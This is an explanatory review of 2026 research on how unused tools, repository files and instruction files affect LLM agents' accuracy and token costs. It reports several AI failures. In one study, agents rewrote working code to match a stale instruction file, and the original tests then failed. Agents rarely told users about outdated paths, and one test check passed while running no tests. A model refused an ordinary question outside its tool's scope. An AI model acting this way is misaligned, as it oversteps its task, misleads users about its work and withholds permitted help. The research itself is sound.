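Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, gave agents 25 tasks in which they had to repair faulty software. Besides their basic coding tools, the agents could consult three services: the software's error logs, the developers' chat and a list of reported issues. Iskandar and Gamez expected only the logs to be useful, so they ran the tasks again without the chat and the issue list, and once more without any of the three. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

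| Services available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and issue list | 8 | 9 |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None | 6 | 5 |

Removing the two unneeded services barely changed the number of repairs, whereas removing the logs as well reduced it by three or four. The agents did use the chat, though. GPT-5.3-Codex queried it 49 times over the 25 tasks, and another model, acting as a judge, rated 42 of those queries as unhelpful. The distraction therefore added steps, even though it had little effect on success. As in ComplexMCP, the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The test also involved only two extra services, which the agents reached through the command line, so it provides little evidence about long lists of tools.

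Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, studied needless calls on a larger scale. Of their 1,076 tasks, 398 require no tools, typically translations and summaries. The models had tools available anyway. GPT-5.5 called at least one on about two-thirds of these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, on about 86%. The calls usually didn't harm the answer. GPT-5.5 still passed 86.7% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.2%.

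Poor judgement doesn't fully explain the habit either. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which tools it would need, without letting it start work, it correctly answered "none" for 68% of these tasks. It then worked without tools on only 33%.

Li, Yue and colleagues also retested models from the GPT and Gemini families after adding ten distractor tools, mostly from the same servers as the tools a task needed. The models were then less likely to both name the right tools in advance and use exactly those, whether tasks needed tools, needed none, or were mixed. On the mixed tasks, many of the models had already been calling the wrong tools even when they had named the right ones. With the distractors, they often failed to name the right ones as well. These results measure tool choice, so the caution about selection tests applies to them too.

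Models stronger than any in these experiments existed by December 2026. The trend from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Flash suggests that long tool lists will affect them less, but GPT-5.5 made needless calls, so some effects of unused tools may persist as models become more capable.

### Is there a limit of 20 or 40 tools?

Developers are often told that an agent becomes unreliable above a fixed number of tools, such as 20 or 40. One source of the lower figure is OpenAI's developer guide, which Microsoft quotes. OpenAI's system accepts up to 128 tools, but the guide suggests using fewer than 20 at a time and adds that "this is just a soft suggestion". People who repeat the advice tend to leave out that qualification. For example, Easterbrook and Payne report it in their talk as keeping the number "well below 20", then count the servers that exceed "this 20-tool threshold".

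There seems to be no general threshold below which agents perform well and above which they perform poorly. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance with more than 300 tools. Qwen3.6-Plus got worse on long lists, but it already chose wrongly 7.6% of the time with 15 tools and still chose correctly in more than three-quarters of cases with 640. GPT-4o-mini did about as well with fifty added mathematics tools as with five.

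The number of tools an agent can be given is limited by caps such as OpenAI's maximum of 128 tools, and by the size of the model's context. How many tools fit in the context depends on the length of their definitions. Li, Song and colleagues could fit 98 of their cloud tools into DeepSeek-V3.2's 128,000-token context. At the average length of ComplexMCP's definitions, more than 1,300 would fit.

Short lists aren't safe either. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found large losses with a single unneeded tool. They wrote easy questions in ten subjects, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, and gave the models one tool from the same subject that couldn't answer them, in this case a lookup for current astronomical data. Each model answered the same 500 questions with and without the tool:

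| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama 3.3 70B usually called the useless tool, which explains much of its drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hardly ever called it, yet its accuracy fell even more. On one weather question, it correctly answered "anemometer" when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Paturi and colleagues think that such models treat the tool's purpose as the limit of what they may talk about. A one-sentence instruction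 about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, which fits this explanation, but it also made models somewhat less likely to use tools they needed.

These were single questions, not agent tasks. A lone weather tool may also be a special case, because it makes the application look like a weather service, which a list of fifty assorted tools would not. If so, adding more tools could reduce this harm. Paturi and colleagues didn't test longer lists, but their result is hard to reconcile with any rule that only counts tools. The same OpenAI guide also advises developers to measure how well their own application performs with different numbers of tools, which is more useful advice, though people repeat it less often.

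## Does showing an agent fewer tools help?

Showing an agent fewer tools helps if the shorter list still contains everything the task requires, and can do serious harm if it doesn't. A shorter list nearly always saves tokens. Choosing the tools is difficult because a program has to work out which ones a task requires before the agent has done it.

### Three ways to shorten the list

A *fixed shortlist* is the simplest method. Before the agent starts, a search program compares the user's request with the name and description of every tool, ranks the tools, and puts the top *k* definitions into the context. The agent uses only those *k* tools for the whole task. Some programs rank by shared words, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Others use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding search can match "reserve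 a room" with a tool called `create_booking`, even though they share no words.

With *search during the task*, the agent starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, the software adds the definitions of matching tools to the context, and the agent calls one of those tools. An agent booking a hotel might search for a booking tool first and look for a calendar tool only when it has to check the dates. A fixed shortlist would need to include the calendar from the start.

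A *state filter* shows only the tools that the agent has enough information to use. Each tool comes with a contract that lists the information it requires and the information it produces. Cancelling a booking, for example, requires a booking number. After every step, the software updates its record of the information the agent has, then updates the list of tools.

### Correcting for luck

The longer a shortlist is, the more likely it is to include the right tool by chance. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a measure they call bits-over-random:

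bits = log₂(*P*_obs / *P*_rand)

*P*_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool. *P*_rand is the share expected if the shortlist were a random list of the same length. If only one of the *N* tools is suitable, a random list of *K* tools includes it with probability *K*/*N*.

Suppose only one of 20 tools is right, and the search always includes it in a list of five. A random list of five would include it 5/20 = 25% of the time, so the search scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. A list of ten that always includes it scores 1 bit, and a list of all 20 scores 0. Each additional bit means the search did twice as well relative to chance.

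If *R* tools are suitable, the chance of a random hit is higher:

*P*_rand = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 58 tools of which four are suitable, even a perfect search can earn only about 1.7 bits with a list of five and 0.28 bits with a list of 20.

The formula gives a full list a score of zero whichever model reads it, because it measures how much the search narrowed the choice, not how well the model then chose. Repantis, Singh and colleagues therefore go too far in linking that zero to the errors agents make when they see every tool. The measure also counts a search as successful if it finds *at least one* suitable tool, which is a poor test for a task that needs six.

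### Requests that need one tool

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used the measure to train a small program that picks a list length for each request. The program goes down a ranked list one tool at a time and decides after each whether to stop. If the right tool is in the list when it stops, the program receives a reward of −log₂(*P*_rand), which is larger for shorter lists. On a pool of 370 functions, its lists averaged 7.4 functions and included the right one for 90.3% of requests. A fixed-length list needed 50 functions to reach 90.8%.

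They then tested whether short lists help a model choose. A retrained version of the program, which produced even shorter lists, supplied Claude Sonnet 4.6 with functions for 120 requests, and the model had to pick exactly one each time:

| List | Average length | Right function in the list | Correct choice when it was there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
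| Always five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

Over all 120 requests, the fixed list of five did slightly better than the adaptive lists, with 88 correct against 86. The percentages, 93.1% for the adaptive lists and 87.1% for the fixed list, cover different requests. Each counts only the requests for which the list contained the right function, and the adaptive lists omitted that function for more of the difficult requests.

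The two-request difference comes from cases where the search had not ranked the right function first. In the 78 requests where it had, the model chose correctly 75 times with the adaptive lists and 74 times with five functions. In the 23 where the right function ranked second to fifth, the model chose correctly about 11 times with the adaptive lists and 14 times with five functions. Shortening the list prevented some confusion, but slightly more often it removed the right function. The test may also overstate the confusion, since the pool contains functions as similar as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and only one of them was accepted.

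This experiment never showed Claude all 370 functions, so it compares short lists with very short ones. The cloud study by Li, Song and colleagues does test the full list of tools in a collection. On the public ToolBench collection, Qwen3.6-Plus picked the target tool 78.2% of the time when shown all 640 tools, and every retrieval method they tried did better. On Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the full list stopped fitting into the model's context at 752 tools, so the complete catalogue of 3,616 required some form of search.

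Their gateway runs a keyword search and an embedding search, merges the two rankings and passes on the top 15 tools. When it searched the complete catalogue, those 15 included the target tool for 98.2% of requests, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for keywords alone. Embeddings handle the product codes that fill cloud tool names badly, while keyword search struggles because users often describe what they want in words that no tool name contains.

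The model picked the target for 81.6% of requests. The search accounts for only 1.8 of the 18.4 points lost. In the other failures, the model had the right tool in a list of 15 and still didn't pick it, so a better search would barely help.

Putting the top 15 tools in the context instead of 372 cut the average selection time from 55.7 seconds to 6.2 seconds, and average token use from about 506,000 to 21,000.

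### Filtering by what comes next

*ToolChoiceConfusion* tests state filters on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Its 100 tools include near-duplicates, unrelated tools, related but wrong tools, tools the agent can't use yet, and risky tools that send, share or delete something.

The filter it proposes searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads from what the agent knows to the goal, and shows only the next tool in that chain rather than every usable tool. If a user wants to move a dentist appointment, the agent knows the date, the description and the new time. Updating the event requires its identifier, which only `search_events` produces, so the agent sees just that tool. Once it has the identifier, it sees `update_event`.

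These are the averages over four models:

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| All that are usable now | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| All in the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Next one in the chain | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

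Keyword shortlists did worse than showing everything, which is unsurprising if they sometimes left out the right tool. The 65% for usable tools is harder to explain. The next tool in the chain is always usable, so that list always contained it, and the list was a seventeenth as long as the full one. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the hidden tools were informative. An agent that can see `update_event` knows that it has to find an event first. If it sees only `search_events` and `create_event`, it may think it should create a new appointment.

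The 99% also depended on the filter doing the planning. The agent could see only the next correct tool, so the model just had to fill in the parameters. The filter needed an accurate contract for each of the 100 tools and a goal written in the same terms, and few collections of MCP servers come with anything like this. The test was also a simulation in which tools returned prepared results. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% with all the tools to 94% with the filter, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with all 100 tools. For them, the filter saved tokens and prevented some wrong calls.

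### Tools that nobody asks for

The strongest evidence against short lists comes from ComplexMCP, the benchmark with 315 tools and 47 tasks. Li and colleagues gave two models either the full list, a search tool to use as they worked, or a fixed shortlist chosen by embeddings. The models completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 315 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
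| Search during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Fixed shortlist of 60 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Fixed shortlist of 30 | 13.5% | 11.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed about 6 tasks with the shortlist of 30 tools, compared with 26 with the full list, a drop far too large to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that tasks depend on tools the request doesn't hint at. For example, someone asks an agent to send a message but doesn't mention that the contact is blocked. A search for tools that resemble "send a message" is unlikely to return one that unblocks people. The hardest task also takes more than 30 tools, so a shortlist of 30 can't include them all.

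The models' errors fit this explanation. With the shortlist of 30, Gemini 3 Flash made about 6.5 calls per task that were correctly written but failed when they ran, compared with 0.7 with the full list. Presumably many failed because an earlier step was impossible without the missing tools. Searching during the task reduced the failures to 1.6, since an agent that learns a contact is blocked can look for a way to unblock it. With search, Gemini 3 Flash made 70.9% of the required changes on average, not very far below the 85.8% with the full list, but a task counts as failed if even one change is missing.

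Retrieval probably looks worse in this experiment than it could, because the search used a small general-purpose embedding model and the agent that searched had no overview of what kinds of tools existed. Long lists also did little to lower these two models' performance, so there was little to gain from hiding tools.

The cloud study found the same gap with a better search. For example, creating a load balancer on Alibaba Cloud typically requires a virtual network first. Ordinary retrieval from the catalogue of 3,616 tools was good at finding the target tool, but it found *all* the prerequisite tools for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1%. Li, Song and colleagues then used the identifiers that one tool produces and another requires to work out in advance which tools depend on which. Automatically adding each tool's prerequisites to the search results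 made the lists complete for every request. These figures measure what was in the lists, not whether agents finished more tasks.

Past use can also show which tools a request needs but doesn't mention. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, use requests an agent has already handled. They keep the agent's answer fixed, delete one tool's output from the record, and measure how much the model's probability for that answer falls. A large fall means the answer relied on that tool. They average the falls over all requests of the same type and keep the tools with the highest averages.

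One of their benchmarks has only 15 tools, but its tasks chain several together. Qwen2.5-7B got 69.6% right with all 15 tools, 19.3% with a keyword shortlist, 20.5% with an embedding shortlist and 82.9% with the list learned from past use. The learned lists beat the full list for all eight models tested. Ordinary retrieval did help on a benchmark of longer conversations, where an embedding shortlist raised Qwen3-4B from 17.7% to 25.6%. The models were all small, and the learned lists work only for kinds of task that come up repeatedly.

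### Anthropic's tool search

Anthropic released a search tool for its Claude models in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the definitions of 58 tools from five common MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation starts. With tool search, the developer still sends every definition to Anthropic but marks most of them as deferred. At first, Claude sees only the search tool and any tools the developer kept loaded. When Claude searches, the system adds the full definitions of matching tools to the conversation.

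In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, the feature raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%, and it cut token use by 85%. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were. In ComplexMCP, searching for tools lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 41.8% to 25.5%. The two tests used different tasks, search methods and tools. The tool definitions in Anthropic's example average about 950 tokens each, ten times as long as ComplexMCP's, so hiding them frees far more of the context. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that the feature improves accuracy less for better models.

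Tool search began as a beta and is now generally available. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, lists support for models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and a limit of 10,000 deferred tools. A search returns five tools unless Claude asks for more. The documentation still recommends the feature for libraries of ten or more tools and reports that accuracy declines at 30 to 50 tools, but it gives no data for newer models.

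*Introducing GPT-5.4* announced OpenAI's own version of tool search. VentureBeat reports that in OpenAI's test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, tool search used 47% fewer tokens than showing every tool and was equally accurate. The token savings alone are a good reason to use it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has since switched to deferred loading, which Vaughan (2026) estimates cuts the tool text at startup from 8,000–24,000 tokens to 800–2,400.

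Each tool search adds a round trip to the model. When the software summarises a long conversation, the agent may also lose the tools it had found and have to search for them again. Anthropic says that with fewer than about ten tools, loading them all is usually faster.

### When is a shorter list worth it?

Suppose that an agent always fails if it lacks a tool it needs. Let *c* be the share of tasks for which the shorter list contains every needed tool, *s* the success rate on those tasks, and *f* the success rate with the full list. The shorter list does better if

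*c* × *s* > *f*

Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.3% with all of ComplexMCP's tools, so a model given a short list would need *c* to exceed 55.3% to beat it, even if the model made no mistakes. Coverage falls as tasks need more tools. A search that finds each tool 95% of the time, independently of the others, would find all the needed tools for only 74% of six-tool tasks.

Hiding tools is therefore most useful when requests need one or two tools that users are likely to describe, when tool definitions are long, or when the model handles long lists poorly. It is risky when tasks depend on steps that users don't mention and the model handles the full list well. In that case, the main reason to hide tools is to save time and money. If the library is too large for the context, some tools have to be hidden anyway.

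Developers can also hide part of a tool's description text while keeping the tool visible. According to Vaughan, Codex shows each tool's name and description and holds back only the full definition, which contains the parameters. Even the name `unblock_contact` is enough to show that contacts can be blocked. Developers can also load related tools together. When Claude finds one of Anthropic's browser tools through a search, the system loads every enabled tool in that set. This adds some clutter, but it keeps the agent from loading the tool that opens a page without the one that clicks on it.

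## Do irrelevant files and notes in a repository mislead coding agents?

Irrelevant files in a repository seem to do a coding agent little harm if it never opens them. Opening them uses tokens, but there is only weak evidence that it makes the agent fail more often. Outdated instructions affect an agent's behaviour much more. They are relevant to the task but wrong, like the old €110 budget in the hotel example, and agents often follow them.

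Irrelevant files and text could make it harder for a coding agent to find the code that needs changing or to change it correctly. Suppose a shop's software charges the wrong delivery fee. The repository contains `delivery.py`, which the software runs, and `delivery_old.py`, an unused backup. A search for "delivery fee" finds both, and an agent that edits the backup instead won't correct the fee. An agent that opens the right file may still have to read 2,000 lines when only 15 matter, and the rest could lead it to make a worse edit.

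The number of tokens a file adds depends on how it enters the context. A file the agent never opens adds at most its name in a folder listing and a few lines in search results. A file the agent opens stays in the context from then on, and an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md is there at every step. Instruction files averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens, in the 138 tasks that *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) drew from real projects. Counted in every call, a file of that length adds up to more than 40,000 tokens over a task of fifty calls.

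### Finding the right file

Agents usually open very few files. In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the files each model opened on the SWE-bench Verified problems it solved. GPT-5 opened 2.15 files on average, and only one file on 53.8% of these problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened about four. By comparison, the repositories in Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 tasks contain 3,337 files on average. But some models open more files. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17 across all the problems, solved or not.

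The most direct test of clutter would be a paired run that only adds unrelated files or old copies to a repository. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. *REPOMIRAGE* comes closest, because one of its three changes to a repository includes decoys:

1. It replaces direct references between files with a chain of four intermediate files.
2. It renames the file that needs editing, puts a folder with the old name in its place that redirects to the renamed file, and adds fake files nearby that resemble the right one but differ in details.
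3. It moves fixed values out of the code into separate data files.

The software still works as before. With all three changes, the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop in success rate (16%) and GPT-4.1 the largest (53%).

Each change lowered success on its own, but the decoys never appeared without the renaming and the redirect, so it is unclear how much harm they did. Some of the drop may also have a cause other than clutter. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that agents do worse on SWE-bench problems when the repository looks different from the public original, which suggests that familiarity with the original from training helps them. Renaming files would remove some of that help.

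In a separate task, Li and colleagues asked agents to work out which of several similar files the software used. The models were right only 28% of the time on average, ranging from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the researchers had hidden the line of code that points to the right file, whereas an agent in the delivery example could look up which file the rest of the software imports. The low scores therefore show that lookalike files are hard to tell apart by their contents, but they probably overstate how often an old backup would fool an agent.

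Comparing small and large repositories gives more natural but less controlled evidence. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known security flaw in a software component affects a project that uses it. The projects range from about 44,000 to 1.9 million lines of code. Even on the largest projects, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 85% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 83.2% on the smallest projects to 71.0% on the largest. Each score covers only 25 tasks, and large projects differ from small ones in more than the amount of irrelevant code. Still, the two stronger models' results suggest that unopened files do little harm by themselves.

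### Editing with less surrounding code

Sam-Bodden's experiment isolates editing, because he gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right files from the start. These are the results for his 70 problems, each of which has a known fix that changes at least two files:

| What the model saw | Problems solved | Average context (tokens) | Context tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
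| Code to be edited, with an outline of the rest | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Code to be edited, with most of the rest removed | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The trimmed context saved a great deal. Per solved problem, it used about a fifth as many tokens as whole files.

The effect of trimming on success is less certain. The model solved seven problems only with the trimmed context and one only with whole files (McNemar test, *p* = 0.07). When Sam-Bodden repeated the trimmed run, its lead over whole files shrank from six problems to four. Trimming also showed the model where to edit, because it saw only the functions it had to change, and Sam-Bodden gives this as a reason not to claim a benefit.

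The model also had only one attempt at each problem, apart from retries when an edit didn't fit the file. It couldn't run tests or open anything else. An agent in ordinary use could recover from a bad first edit, so clutter might harm it less. The agent could also fetch code that had been cut by mistake.

In a smaller test, Sam-Bodden asked the model 45 questions about how certain pieces of code behave. It answered 27 correctly when it saw the code and 4 when it saw a prose summary. Summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no more useful than those by a three-billion-parameter model. Replacing surrounding code with a summary may therefore be reasonable, but the agent needs to see the code it is working on.

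### Removing lines as the agent reads

In practice, no one can tell the agent in advance which lines it will need. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a filter that chooses those lines while the agent works. They first measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 used tokens on SWE-bench Verified and found that 76% went to reading and searching files, 12% to running programs and 12% to editing.

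With the filter, an agent that opens a file can attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model gives each token in the file a score for its relevance to the question, then averages the scores over each line:

line score = (sum of the scores of its tokens) / (number of tokens in the line)

Before the agent sees the file, the filter removes lines that score below a fixed threshold. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the whole file.

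*SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same team's successor, uses the agent model's own internal activations while the model reads a file to predict which lines to keep. It needs neither the question nor the second model. The agent sees the full text once, and only the shortened version stays in its history.

These are the results on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Filter | Solved without it | Solved with it | Change in tokens |
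|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 353 | 360 | −23% |
| GLM-4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 277 | 283 | −38% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner | 326 | 347 | +15% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner Pro | 326 | 345 | +7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner | 341 | 320 | −8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner Pro | 341 | 335 | −14% |

Removing irrelevant lines saved tokens and slightly raised success in the first two rows, but the other four don't show both benefits. MiMo-V2-Flash solved more problems but used more tokens because it made more calls. With SWE-Pruner Pro, for example, it averaged 112 calls per problem instead of 95. Qwen3-Coder-Next used fewer tokens but solved fewer problems.

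All the changes in success are between 1 and 4 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent on this benchmark can differ by that much. The two results for MiMo-V2-Flash also share one baseline score, as do the two for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A baseline that was low by chance would make both filters look helpful, and a high one would make both look harmful.

Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 288 problems with LongCodeZip, an older filter that ranks whole functions, down from 341 without it. This larger loss, of almost 11 percentage points, is harder to explain by chance. The filter may well have removed code that the agent needed, and the main danger in hiding tools is likewise that the agent loses one it needs.

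### Notes from earlier tasks

Some agents can consult notes on their past work. These notes are more tempting than random files, because a note about a similar bug in the same project may look useful but point to the wrong fix.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, tested this with 99 problems, each related to one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already attempted. They saved full records of 300 earlier attempts, averaging about 25,600 tokens, and short summaries averaging 217 tokens. In some runs the agent chose what to read, and in others the researchers supplied the record or summary of the related problem. They also tried several programs that store and retrieve notes. The results for short notes were:

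| Notes available | Right note found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% |
| Summaries, chosen by the agent | 36% | 22% |
| Mem0 | 39% | 24% |
| OpenViking | 52% | 29% |
| Supermemory | 60% | 30% |
| The right summary, supplied by the researchers | 100% | 34% |

Success rises with the share of problems for which the agent gets the right note, and when that share is below about 40%, the notes seem to do more harm than good. But each percentage point is about one problem, so the drop from 26% to 22% is only four problems and could be chance. The programs also differ in how they write notes and how many they retrieve. The results are stronger evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a well-chosen summary helps than for their conclusion that a badly chosen one hurts.

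When the agent chose freely from the full records, it found the right one for only 18% of problems, and the records it read first averaged 137,000 tokens. It solved 26% of the problems, the same as with no records, but the average cost per problem rose by about a quarter, from $0.79 to $0.98. The large amount of mostly unhelpful material therefore had no visible effect on success, although 99 problems are too few to rule out a modest one.

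### Instruction files that are always loaded

Developers write AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files to help agents, so most of their contents are relevant to the project. But much of a file may be irrelevant to any one task. For example, an agent fixing a bug in the delivery fee doesn't need the rules for translating the website.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 problems from well-known projects and on their own set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones. The agents worked with no instruction file, with a model-generated one, or, for the 138 tasks only, with the one the project's developers had provided.

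Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. Generated files lowered the average by 0.5% on the well-known projects and by 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. But the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038).

Generated files raised the cost by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The extra text explains only part of the increase, because the agents also ran more tests, searched more files and took two to four more steps per task. They followed the files closely, too. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than once in a hundred tasks when the file didn't mention it.

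The instruction files didn't help agents find code faster either. Many contain an overview of the repository, but agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, even though it was already in the context.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller study with newer models. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, attempted 17. They worked without an instruction file, with the file always loaded, or with topic pages that they could open when they chose. With three attempts per version, this gave 288 scored runs:

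| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Available on request | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no significant effect on success, but the study could easily have missed one. He calculated that it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. His result agrees with that of Gloaguen and colleagues, which is much stronger evidence.

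The two studies differ on how instruction files affect the resources agents use. For Codex, Khatri found almost no change in time, tool calls or output tokens. In one project, the instruction file seemed to cut Claude Code's working time by about a quarter. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, and the agent ran that set 2.4 times per attempt on average, compared with 3.7 times without the warning. Only five tasks came from this project, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Still, the example shows why an average across instruction files means little, since a line that prevents a slow step can save more time than the whole file adds, while a line that recommends extra checks adds work to every task.

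A file's content also appears to matter more than its length. In Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex passed 99.0% of hidden tests with no file, 67.7% with a one-page rules file that called for a feature unwanted in the tasks, and 100% with a neutral file of equal length.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

Instruction files go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of these files after adding them. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

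Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with `print` when every module used `logging`. Each type of conflict also appeared in reverse, so a model's general preference for `logging` couldn't decide the result. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

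The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. They usually did so even when they had noticed the conflict. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

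Xu and Wu attribute this to how each source reaches the model. The application presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output, mainly to defend against injection attacks. To test the explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that obeyed the most specific instruction would behave the same way.

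It's also debatable whether the agents were wrong to follow the file. Suppose a team decides to switch from `print` to `logging`, writes the new rule first and plans to convert the old modules gradually. Its repository would look just like one of Xu and Wu's projects, but the file would be right and the code out of date. Xu and Wu's sentence would make the agent keep using `print`. The request to report conflicts is useful in both cases, since someone on the team probably knows which source is current.

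Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated lines that developers had really left in their files. They chose three lines from three active projects, each naming a folder or file that had since moved. One gave a command for running tests, one said where a certain piece of code was, and one described how to add a component. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. With the outdated line in place, the results were:

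| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents fixed nearly every bug whatever version of the line they had, so counting only successes would have shown no harm. But the bugs were mostly small ones that the researchers had introduced, and detours might cause more failures on harder tasks.

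The line about the location of code is the most informative about irrelevant material, because no task required the file it named. The agents had the line in their context throughout and worked on code in the same package, but they never went to the old location, and they needed about as many tool calls as with the corrected line. This is only one line in one project, but it suggests that even wrong information may do little harm when the task gives the agent no reason to use it.

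Every task required running tests, so nearly every agent used the outdated test command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory and detected no change in cost for the smaller model or for the other two lines.

The test command also created a risk that the success rate and the number of calls don't show. It pointed to an old folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The system still reported success, because the agents had passed the command's output through another program to shorten it, and that program finished normally. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. The fixes were correct, but a wrong one could have passed the same check.

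Agents that followed an outdated path almost always recovered, usually by searching for the new location. They told the user about the problem in only 21 of 133 cases, and none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would find the same outdated path there.

Deleting an outdated line was less effective than correcting it. With the procedure deleted, agents still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, apparently because the code's layout suggested it. With the test command deleted, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 calls, as many as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. With the corrected lines, no agent used an old path.

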